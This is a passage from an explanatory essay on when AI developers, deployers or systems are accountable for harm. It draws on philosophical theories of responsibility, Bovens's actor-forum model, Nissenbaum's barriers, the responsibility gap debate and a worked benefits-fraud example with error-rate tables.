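# When an AI developer, deployer or system is accountable for harm

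## What does it mean to be accountable for a harm?

Being accountable for a harm means being required by others to explain it, face their judgment and bear the consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), recounts a history that begins in 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now call their rulers to account instead. People also apply the word to companies, professions and, more recently, AI. With AI, they apply it to the developer (the organisation that builds or trains the system), the deployer (whoever uses the system on or for others) and sometimes the system itself.

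Accountability has no settled meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a reviewer who counted 113 distinct conceptions of the term in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. In debates about AI, some writers mean only that an algorithm complies with existing legal standards, while others mean that everything about it is morally justifiable. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) finds that they often talk past each other as a result. It helps to separate five things that often occur together but can occur separately.

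| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a harm | Something one did helped to bring the harm about | A toddler knocks a vase off a shelf |
| Attributability | Others can credit the act to the agent as its own | A man who despises a colleague humiliates him in a meeting |
| Answerability | Others can rightly ask the agent for its reasons | A teacher fails an essay and the student asks why |
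| Accountability | Others can demand an explanation, judge the agent and impose consequences | A tenant who plays loud music at night has to explain himself to the neighbours and make amends |
| Liability | The law imposes a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, with or without moral blame | A careful owner has to pay for a dog bite because the local law makes all owners pay |

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. This person clearly played a part in causing the explosion, but it is very doubtful that they are to blame for it. People can also be accountable for a harm when they did nothing wrong themselves. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the view that a person can be accountable for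 what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The distinction between attributability and accountability comes from an argument about people with terrible upbringings. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. He tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is happy to be a man who wants this. His cruelty expresses his own values, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his childhood left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She concludes that theories based only on whether an act expresses a person's real self capture a superficial kind of responsibility.

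In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Gary Watson replied to Wolf, denying that attributing an act to someone is superficial. An act that flows from a person's values shows where that person stands on moral questions, and people reasonably care a great deal about this. But he agreed with Wolf that responsibility involves more than attribution. People also make demands on one another and, in Watson's words, "respond adversely to one another's failures to comply". Because adverse treatment can be unfair, accountability may have conditions that attributability lacks. Levy summarises the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* by saying that an agent is accountable for an action when others can fairly apply sanctions for it. On this view JoJo's cruelty is his own, but it is an open question whether he is accountable for it.

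Some philosophers, called "attributionists", reject the extra conditions. They hold that others may blame an agent for a wrong that expresses the agent's own judgment, however bad the agent's childhood was. Several of them understand blame as a form of moral protest, and a victim can have good reason to protest against a wrongdoer who could not have known better.

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds answerability as a separate sense of responsibility. In one example, George ignores his wife Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flower, every anniversary, until she gives up hoping for anything better. In another, Martha finds proof that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. George is answerable for the carnations, which means Martha can assess his reasons and think less of him. He is accountable for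 the affairs, and open to sanction, because he has broken a demand that defines the marriage. Shoemaker also thinks that an attitude can be attributable to a person who is not answerable for it. A serial killer's mother may go on caring for her son although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals a good deal about her, but Shoemaker thinks there would be no point in asking her to justify it.

The three senses were meant to help with hard cases. In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker starts from people's mixed feelings about agents with conditions such as dementia, clinical depression or psychopathy, who seem responsible in some ways and not in others. He explains these feelings by tying each sense to a different feature of the agent. Judgments of attributability concern character, judgments of answerability concern the evaluation of reasons, and judgments of accountability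 concern regard for other people.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks people are morally responsible for something if it makes sense to ask them to justify it. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, so nobody is morally responsible for their height. She then changes the anniversary story so that Martha loses patience and snaps at George about the carnations. George's conduct is the same, and it would be odd if he had moved from being answerable to being accountable because his wife raised her voice. For Smith, the affairs are just a more serious failing than the flowers. She also objects to treating attributability as a kind of responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what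 a sufferer does, yet most people do not hold the sufferer responsible for it or call them a coward for staying indoors.

Smith's version of the carnations story is a strong objection to sorting kinds of responsibility by how the victim reacts, but a weaker objection to using separate terms for them. Smith accepts that the severity of a response should vary with the seriousness of the failure, the relationship between the parties and perhaps the critic's own standing. So whether someone owes reasons and what others may do to them afterwards remain separate questions, even if a single kind of responsibility underlies both. The field also has no consensus that could settle the matter. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists its competing theories from (a) to (z) and calls the result "alphabet soup".

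*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction between owing reasons and deserving blame to the principal, the party for whom an AI agent acts. The principal must first answer for what happened, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. Antony Duff's *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* similarly separates answerability from liability, and Duff holds, against Shoemaker, that answerability works the same way in morals and in law.

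### Actors and forums

Most of this debate concerns the agent who acted. Watson remarked that responsibility has three parts, since someone is responsible "to others for something". *Holding others responsible* cites this remark and criticizes theorists for neglecting the people to whom the agent is responsible. Political scientists have studied those people more closely.

Bovens, a professor of public administration, needed a definition of accountability narrow enough to test whether European Union officials and agencies were accountable at all. In everyday politics, "accountable" is often just praise for open and fair conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, which is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its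 conduct to the forum, which can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

The process starts with the explanation. The actor informs the forum about what it did and, after a failure, usually has to give its reasons as well. Propaganda does not qualify, and neither does information that the actor hands out to the public at large. Next the forum asks questions. It can challenge the information as inadequate or the conduct as illegitimate. For this reason Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite of accountability and no more than that: an agency can publish all its files without any particular body ever examining them. The forum then passes judgment, for example by approving the annual accounts or condemning an official in public. Finally the actor may face consequences. (Bovens counts three stages and treats consequences as part of the third, but it is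 easier to see what is missing from a given arrangement if they stand apart.)

Scholars disagree about whether that last stage is essential. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes an account from information that the actor volunteers at no risk. Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's powers. Clause 61 provided for a forum of twenty-five elected barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress. If he refused, the barons could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun takes to mean military force.

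The consequences of being held accountable need not be drastic. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because an ombudsman can be very effective in securing redress, despite having no formal power to punish in many countries. Bad publicity can also be a consequence. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on work about public services, list remedies that include correcting the error, paying compensation and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur. A person who has lost money through someone else's mistake may care more about these remedies than about punishment.

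In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read Bovens as leaving four questions to answer in each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Bovens's own last question is why the actor feels compelled to give an account. Cooper and colleagues use their question about circumstances to cover the nature of the obligation, meaning what explanations and answers the actor owes the forum.

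### An invented example: the benefits case

Later sections return to the following invented case. A firm builds a model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. A public agency buys the model and runs it on incoming claims. The model flags an honest claimant, an official at the agency stops her payments because of the flag, and she falls behind on her rent. In the terms above, the firm is the developer, the agency is the deployer, and the lost payments are an adverse effect, meaning a harm or wrongful loss that an AI system's output helps cause.

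The agency is the obvious candidate for accountability because it stopped the payments, but the firm is another because its model produced the flag. Managers, engineers and caseworkers within these organisations also contributed, and Bovens discusses this difficulty as the problem of many hands. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Legal forums often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out who did what. Bovens considers individual judgment the most morally adequate. In the benefits case, it would mean asking how much the official who stopped the payments knew about the model's mistakes.

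A forum has to decide which complaint it is examining, because the firm might have a good answer to one and the agency to another. The clearest harm is the missing payments, which led to rent arrears. The claimant may also object that the agency treated her as a fraudster, or that it gave her no chance to reply before it acted.

Whoever is accountable for a harm may have to answer to several parties. Cooper and colleagues hold that a person who suffers harm through someone's blameworthy action almost always deserves a place in the forum, which would give the claimant a right to demand explanations. Suppose she can also appeal to a tribunal. The agency may also have to answer to auditors and to the minister who oversees it, and each of these will apply its own standards. An auditor could be satisfied that the model saves money while the tribunal finds that the agency treated the claimant unlawfully.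 The firm is in a different position because its contract is with the agency and it may never have dealt with the claimant. Lechterman reports a similar pattern at the World Bank, which two political scientists found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

Different parties can become accountable under different circumstances. Suppose the claimant's appeal obliges the agency to give the tribunal its reasons for stopping the payments, answer questions about them, and restore the money if those reasons are inadequate. Saying that the model flagged her would explain the decision but not justify it. The firm that built the model might have obligations only when the agency complains about the model's performance, and only those set out in the contract. The claimant could then win her appeal without ever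 hearing from the firm.

Filling in the blanks settles who may ask and who has to reply, but not how the tribunal should judge the replies. Lechterman points out that accountability checks compliance with standards but cannot supply them. The tribunal would need to know whether anyone was at fault, meaning that they failed to act as they should have, and whether that failure helped cause the loss. It would need records of how the firm built and tested the model and how the agency handled this claim. It might ask what the firm had promised the agency, and what the agency had promised the people who live on its payments. It would also want to know whether the firm and the agency lacked the skill to get the claim right, or had it but did not care enough about the claimant to use it.

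## When is a developer or deployer to blame for what its AI does?

A developer or deployer is normally to blame for a harm only if four conditions hold: it helped to cause the harm, it was at fault, it knew or could have known that harm might follow, and it had enough control to act differently. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) takes the conditions of control and knowledge from Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an action only if it originates in them and they know what they are doing. The other two conditions come from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who analysed blame as causation plus fault.

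### The four conditions

Causation is the easiest condition to meet, because a cause does not have to be the only cause or the most important one. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a test from legal theory called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of events that together guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that event. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Lifting it takes only two people, so the rescue would have succeeded if any one of them had not helped. But each walker belongs to a pair that could lift the trunk, and neither member of a pair could lift it alone, so all three helped to cause the rescue.

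In the benefits case, the model's flag and the official's decision both contributed to the loss, so the firm and the agency both pass the test. Many other people may pass it too. Coeckelbergh points out that AI software has a long history involving people who supply, collect, process and sell data, as well as those who write code.

Not everyone who contributes to a harm is at fault for it. Braham and van Hees note that fault can be hard to find. In their example, no herder does anything obviously wrong by bringing animals to graze on a shared pasture, yet together the herders destroy the grass. Porter and colleagues ask whether an actor fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people generally expect of one another. The firm might fall short by never testing its model on honest claims, or by keeping the error rate from its customer. The agency might fall short by letting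 officials stop payments on a flag alone, without first writing to the claimant. The harm also depends on how carefully the agency uses the model, since carelessness can cause a lot of damage even with a well-built model, and careful checks can catch a poor model's mistakes.

The knowledge condition excuses people who could not have foreseen the harm, such as someone who flips a switch and sets off an unexpected explosion. With AI, knowledge is often split between the parties. A developer usually knows how often its model made mistakes in tests, while a deployer knows what happens to people when it makes one. Some risks are well known in the field. Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman described bias in computer systems in the 1990s, and *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2023, traces much of it to historical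 data about biased human decisions. A firm that trains a fraud model on old investigations would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen this risk.

Control concerns whether the actor had a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees imagine a driver who hands over a car to an armed thief, who then uses it in a bank robbery in which innocent people are hurt. The driver chose to hand over the car and contributed to the harm, but is not responsible because there was no reasonable alternative.

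A developer has most of its control before release, when it chooses the training data, decides how suspicious a claim must look before the model flags it, and agrees or refuses to sell. A deployer later controls whether to use the model and what to do with its output. Coeckelbergh discusses automated missile defences, which operate too fast for anyone to intervene. Nobody can be at fault for failing to intervene, but somebody chose to install a system that leaves no time to do so. The debate over responsibility gaps centres on whether such earlier choices always give someone enough control. These gaps are harms for which it seems someone should answer, although nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

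### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum used Feinberg's analysis to explain why people so often failed to answer for harms involving computers. In her view, accountable people step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She feared that fewer people would do so, partly out of honest confusion about who was to blame and partly to avoid the question. She identified four barriers that each make it harder to see that someone is to blame or to make them answer. In 2022 Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited all four for machine learning.

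The first barrier is "many hands", which makes it hard to tell who caused a harm. Often nobody at a company is in charge of every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more stages and more people. One team defines the task and gathers data, another chooses a type of model, others train many versions and pick the best, and another monitors the model in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow during the choice of model. Developers also build on general-purpose models that large companies have already trained, and many people worked on each of those too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing such harms is a solvable technical problem. They suggest audits at every stage, so that investigators can connect a harm with the stage that produced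 it.

Calling software errors "bugs" can hide a developer's fault. Nissenbaum objected to developers who treated these errors as natural hazards for which nobody was to blame. Which errors count as unavoidable changes over time, since a new debugging tool can make it careless to miss an error that developers once could not have prevented. Machine learning has had the opposite effect, making more errors count as unavoidable, because its models work statistically and experts expect them to get some cases wrong. Experts even distrust a model with perfect accuracy, because it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new examples.

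Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it reaches that accuracy, its developers can say they expected the errors. If it performs much worse, they can call the drop a bug, when the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients it is used on.

When people blame the computer, they lose sight of the humans who had control. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues think the temptation has grown now that companies describe their systems as intelligent, and that blaming mathematics is a subtler form of the same mistake. After critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and that its tool looked unbiased under one of them. Developers can also blame chance, since shuffling the order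 of the training examples can change how well a model detects tumours. But people decide what error rate to accept and how many training runs to compare. Cooper and colleagues warn that a developer can call a mistake a bug and then, if that excuse fails, call it part of the model's normal margin of error.

Ownership without liability lets a company that meets the four conditions avoid answering for harm, even though it doesn't hide any of those conditions. Nissenbaum was describing software firms that claimed strong property rights over their products but disclaimed responsibility for the results in their licences. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now cite trade secrets when they refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems. Some manufacturers also shift blame to the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. In the benefits case, the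 firm might own the model, profit from it, decline to show the tribunal how it works and point to a contract that makes the agency responsible for every decision.

Some of these barriers are easier to overcome than others. Many hands is largely a problem of missing information. The excuse about bugs depends on what a profession is willing to accept, and Cooper and colleagues offer an encouraging example. Many computer scientists worked on training methods to correct for discrimination by algorithms, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable result of biased data. A developer who ignores those methods now has a weaker excuse.

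### A formal definition of responsibility

To judge a particular case, we need to know exactly what the causal and knowledge conditions require. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines them precisely enough for an AI system to use in its own decisions. It assumes that the third condition, control, is met so that it can focus on these two.

Beckers starts from the work of Braham and van Hees, who use game theory. Their NESS test links each person's strategy to the outcome without any intermediate steps. Beckers objects with an example in which two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first assassin's bullet hits slightly earlier, and the victim collapses, so the second bullet misses. Only the first assassin caused the death, but a model without intermediate steps cannot represent which bullet hit.

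Applying NESS to each link in a chain of events solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the first assassin doesn't shoot and the second one's bullet kills the victim. Not shooting is a link in the chain that let the second bullet hit, so the test counts it as a cause of death. Beckers therefore also requires that the action make a difference, meaning that some alternative would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it.

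His knowledge condition compares the action that the agent took with the alternatives. Using the agent's own estimates of probability from before the action, it holds if there was an alternative for which one of the following is true:

1. The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent was a cause of it.

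Braham and van Hees instead ask whether the agent could have lowered the probability of *being a cause*. To show why this goes wrong, Beckers describes a bomb with two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. The first assassin controls switch 1 and the second controls switch 2. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1, and turns on switch 2 to make sure the bomb explodes. The first assassin then leaves switch 1 off, so detonator 2 sets off the bomb.

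| Second assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that this choice is a cause of it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The probabilities in the last column depend on switch 1. If both switches are on, only detonator 3 works, and switch 2 contributes nothing. Turning on switch 2 is therefore a cause only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, detonators 1 and 3 both work. Detonator 1 needs switch 2 to be off, so leaving switch 2 off counts as a cause, with a probability of 0.6.

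The second assassin is not responsible under the test that Beckers attributes to Braham and van Hees, because the assassin picked the option less likely to make them a cause of the explosion. That is plainly wrong, since the assassin guaranteed an explosion. Under Beckers's definition, the second assassin is responsible, because leaving the switch off would have reduced the probability of an explosion from 1 to 0.6. He also defines a degree of responsibility, which in this case is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.4.

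The second clause deals with people who say the harm would have happened anyway. Each member of a ten-person firing squad can reason that the prisoner will die whether or not they shoot. No single shot changes the probability of death, so none of the ten is to blame under the first clause. All ten are to blame under the second, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the death any more likely. The second clause would also apply to an AI firm that defended a harmful sale by saying a competitor was ready to supply an identical model.

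One weakness of the definition here is that it relies on what the agent believed. An agency that never asked about errors, and sincerely assumed there were none, would not be responsible for them. Porter and colleagues ask what an actor could reasonably have foreseen, which is a better standard for organisations that have the means to find out.

### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues adapt a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, role responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a role), legal liability, and moral responsibility. They divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, using Watson's terms. In their version, an outcome is attributable to an actor who helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The actor is also accountable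 if it fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

The senses of responsibility are connected, but one does not guarantee another. Causing a harm is necessary for liability and attributability, but people easily treat it as sufficient. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

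They test the framework on a fictional accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship remotely and sees that it is heading for a crewed ship. Before the operator can change course, the connection fails and the cargo ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The cargo ship's image-recognition model cannot identify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expects the cargo ship to follow the collision regulations. By the time they realise that it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

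The remote operator had no control over the failure to send a signal, but might still be to blame for something else, such as not warning the other ship when that was possible. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and probably could have foreseen that dirty lenses would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer could have decided that the system was not ready for use. It is less clear what the manufacturer could have foreseen. It could not have known about this particular ship, in this rain and at this angle, but a model of this kind will inevitably fail to identify some obstacles. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that such failures were serious enough to kill someone.

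Porter and colleagues also warn against blaming only the person closest to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a whole system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Porter and colleagues consider the safety driver certainly negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

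### Foreseeing victims and foreseeing numbers

The question about the manufacturer also arises in the benefits case. Suppose the agency runs the model on 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and the model catches 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
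| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The firm could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 claims correctly. Yet about 85% of its flags are wrong, because honest claims so heavily outnumber fraudulent ones. A model that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. If half the claims were fraudulent, the same model would produce 45,000 correct flags and only 2,500 wrong ones. Working out how many flags will be wrong therefore requires both the firm's error rates and the rate of fraud among the agency's claimants, so the firm and the agency each have a reason to ask the other for the information they lack.

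The firm and the agency might argue that they did not foresee the harm to this claimant, because nobody could have predicted before the model ran that she would be one of the 4,950. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers tend to analyse foresight as true belief. An agency with the right figures would have a true belief that thousands of honest people would be flagged, but no belief about whether she would be one of them.

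Braham and van Hees draw a distinction that might support this defence. Someone who vetoes every female candidate for the leadership of a union is responsible for the election of a man, but need not be responsible for the election of Bob. Similarly, the agency might accept responsibility for wrong flags occurring but deny responsibility for hers. But the comparison is weak, because other people's votes made Bob the winner, while the agency's own official decided to stop this claimant's payments. Not knowing who the victim will be is also a poor excuse in general. A person who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame even though they don't know whose car they will hit.

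Beckers's definition does not require the agent to foresee a particular victim either. Running the model gave every honest claimant a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the agency could have lowered that chance by checking claims differently or not at all. If the agency knew the figures, it is responsible for the claimant's loss. This is a low bar, since almost any fraud check puts some honest people at risk. Beckers treats responsibility as a step before blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was compared with the alternatives and on what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

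Foreseeing the number of victims is therefore enough to meet the knowledge condition, but it does not establish fault. A hospital that screens healthy people for cancer knows that some of them will get false alarms, and most people do not blame it for that. The agency's fault depends on what it did with the flags. If each flag led to a letter asking for documents, 4,950 honest people would have had some extra paperwork and the agency would have found 900 frauds. Many people would accept that. If each flag stopped the payments at once, 4,950 honest people would have lost income that they needed for rent and food. The forecast is the same in both cases, but only the second policy looks like a serious failure of care. The firm shares the fault if it recommended that policy, or hid the figures that would have exposed it. (A court deciding a negligence claim would apply its own test of foreseeability.)

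Before the model flagged anyone, no one knew which of the 99,000 honest claimants would suffer. The official who stopped the payments had a particular claimant's name and file, and the figures imply an 85% chance that she was honest. Harm to her was therefore likely, not just foreseeable. An official who knew the figures and stopped her payments without checking would have little excuse. But if managers had described the model as 95% accurate and allowed a few minutes for each of the 5,850 flags, the official would have lacked the knowledge and practical control that blame requires, and most of the blame would belong to the managers.

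## Who is accountable when nobody could foresee or control the harm?

Sometimes a machine causes harm even though everyone involved seems to have taken proper care. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such cases common, and that holding anyone responsible for them would be unjust. Philosophers have been responding to his argument ever since.

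### Matthias's argument

People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what happens while it works as specified, and its manufacturer responsible for what happens when it doesn't. Matthias gives the example of a candle. If the house burns down during ordinary use, the person who lit the candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He thinks this division is fair because instructions, whether written or implied, tell operators what to expect and so give them control.

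Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this division. Matthias describes an office tower whose lifts learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. The delay wasn't a defect in the ordinary sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, and its designer has to permit them.

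The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control.
2. When a machine does the harm, this knowledge and control must extend to the particular behaviour that caused it.
3. When a machine goes on learning in use, nobody has that knowledge and control.
4. Nobody can make up for the lack by agreeing to be responsible.
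5. Society will go on using such machines.
6. Therefore, some harms will occur for which it is unjust to hold anybody responsible.

Matthias does not state premises 2 and 4, but his conclusion depends on them. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. Premise 5 rules out the easy solution of banning the machines. Matthias thinks most people would reject a ban because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.

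Premise 2 is doubtful, since people can foresee the number of victims without knowing who they will be, as in the benefits case. Matthias dismisses such statistical predictions because they can't rule out a particular error. But in another of his examples, a system diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, and its makers designed it to give false alarms rather than miss a cancer. They made a choice about the patients who will get those alarms, and it is reasonable to ask them to defend it.

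A fair test of the replies needs a case in which nobody is at fault. Suppose the benefits model keeps learning from new claims. The firm has tested it thoroughly, the agency inspects it every month, and an official checks each flag. Between two inspections, the model learns a false pattern that misleads even a careful official, and the claimant loses her payments.

### Do people really lack control?

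Johannes Himmelreich rejects premise 3. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* discusses his example of a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander did not choose these victims but did decide whether to send the drone, and Himmelreich thinks being in command can give a person enough control to be responsible. His view is more convincing for the decision to use the drone than for the drone's mistake. A commander with excellent evidence that the drone could recognise a surrender would have controlled the risk, but not how the drone classified these soldiers.

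Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that premise 3 matters in many real cases. He argues that a gap can open only if neither carelessness nor malice caused the harm, which excludes most of the usual examples. This condition also excludes the original benefits case, in which managers hid the model's weaknesses and rushed the official. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* replies that exceptions are easy to imagine. Several people might build an AI tool in a garage, each working on a separate part. Perhaps none of them knows or controls enough to be responsible for all the harm it does, and the group may be too loose to count as an organisation that could be responsible instead.

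Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that there is no responsibility gap, because existing practices of holding people responsible can cover the new technology. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. If he is right, premise 1 describes those practices too narrowly. People already expect explanations and apologies from someone who was not fully in control, such as the owner of a dog that bites a visitor. But even if these practices are flexible, a claimant may still not know whom to ask.

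### Answering for what one delegates

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), Zoë Porter accepts premise 3 for some harms. In one of her examples, robots in a care home help residents to stand up, adapting to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The robot treats the noise as a reason to pull harder, and wrenches his shoulders and wrists. No human carer would have done this, and the designers never intended the robot to do so.

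Porter disputes premise 2. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little awareness or control at that moment, but people trace responsibility back to the decision to drink and drive. She argues that responsibility for a machine's actions likewise traces back to the people who delegated the task. They started the task and authorised the machine to take a person's place, so the results are attributable to them as if they had acted themselves. Merely starting something would not be enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

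Several people can delegate the same task. With a self-driving car, they are the owner who sends it on a journey, the regulators who approve the car and the engineers who set the limits of its behaviour. Porter does not count people less directly involved, such as a computer scientist whose discovery the engineers used.

Attributability makes these people open to moral judgment, but they are not always to blame. To avoid blame, they must have taken proper care, considered moral questions such as whether the risk falls fairly, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Using robots to clear minefields might pass this test. Porter also imagines a woman called Jacinta, whose self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. Convenience may not be a good enough purpose, in which case Jacinta is to blame for an injury she could not have foreseen.

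This standard for blame seems too strict. If the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, blaming her for using it would penalise the choice that puts fewer children at risk. The comparison with a drunk driver is also imperfect, because drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, while careful delegation is not. Porter's account of attributability is more persuasive because it relies on authorisation. A person who sends someone else to negotiate a contract cannot disown the terms just because they are surprising. In the faultless version of the benefits case, the agency gave the model work that caseworkers used to do, so it cannot disown the lost payments.

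### Accepting responsibility by choice

The gap would also close if somebody could volunteer to be responsible, which premise 4 rules out. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander accept responsibility in advance for everything autonomous weapons do. To hold the post, the commander would have to agree to take the blame and the punishment, even without any other causal connection to the harm. They compared this with a patient who accepts some of the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

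Maximilian Kiener objected in 2022 that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreeing to be blamed, just as they cannot make themselves deserve hatred. Blame is inappropriate if the commander did nothing wrong, and if the commander did do something wrong, blame is appropriate with or without the agreement. Criminal law does sometimes punish people without proof of fault, but forcing commanders to accept such liability would expose them to the stigma of a war crime they could not prevent, while letting them refuse it leaves nobody accountable.

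These objections concern blame and punishment, and are much weaker against compensation. A firm can promise to pay anyone its model harms, and the promise binds the firm even if it did nothing wrong. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a related proposal by Christian List, who would require someone to accept strict liability before an AI system goes on the market.

In 2022, Kiener proposed instead that people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm. He compared this to promising, which gives the recipient control over what she is owed, since she can insist on it or release the other person from it. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation. Someone involved in developing or using the AI system can satisfy this interest by declaring, "I will answer for this." The declaration creates a duty to explain, and perhaps to apologise and prevent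 a repetition. A stranger has no such power, and a victim might well find a stranger's declaration insulting.

On this view, people can choose to become accountable, which gives them duties to explain and make amends but does not make them deserve blame. They can often avoid these duties by declining, and Kiener conceded that his proposal might only narrow the gap. He added that refusing can be wrong if the harm is severe and nobody else can answer for it, and that accepting answerability could be a condition of certain jobs. This is a problem for his view, because if the head of the agency would wrong the claimant by refusing to answer, she seems to owe an answer before she declares anything. Kiener replied that a declaration still makes a vague duty more definite and gives the victim a particular person to hold to it.

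There is also the question of when others may press someone to volunteer. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* proposes six conditions:

- The situation threatens more than trivial harm.
- It is unavoidable, or there are reasons to permit it.
- Someone can address the harm.
- Addressing it would serve a purpose of responsibility, such as compensation or apology.
- There are reasons to call on a particular person.
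- Nothing else would serve that purpose.

The last condition could give different results for different remedies. If a public fund repaid the claimant, nobody would need to volunteer to compensate her, but the fund could not apologise on behalf of the people who stopped her payments.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people can owe an answer for a harm even if they were not at fault and never volunteered to answer for it, which makes answerability much harder to escape by declining it. He calls this strict moral answerability. It is enough that a person caused or contributed to the harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He therefore rejects premise 1 for answerability.

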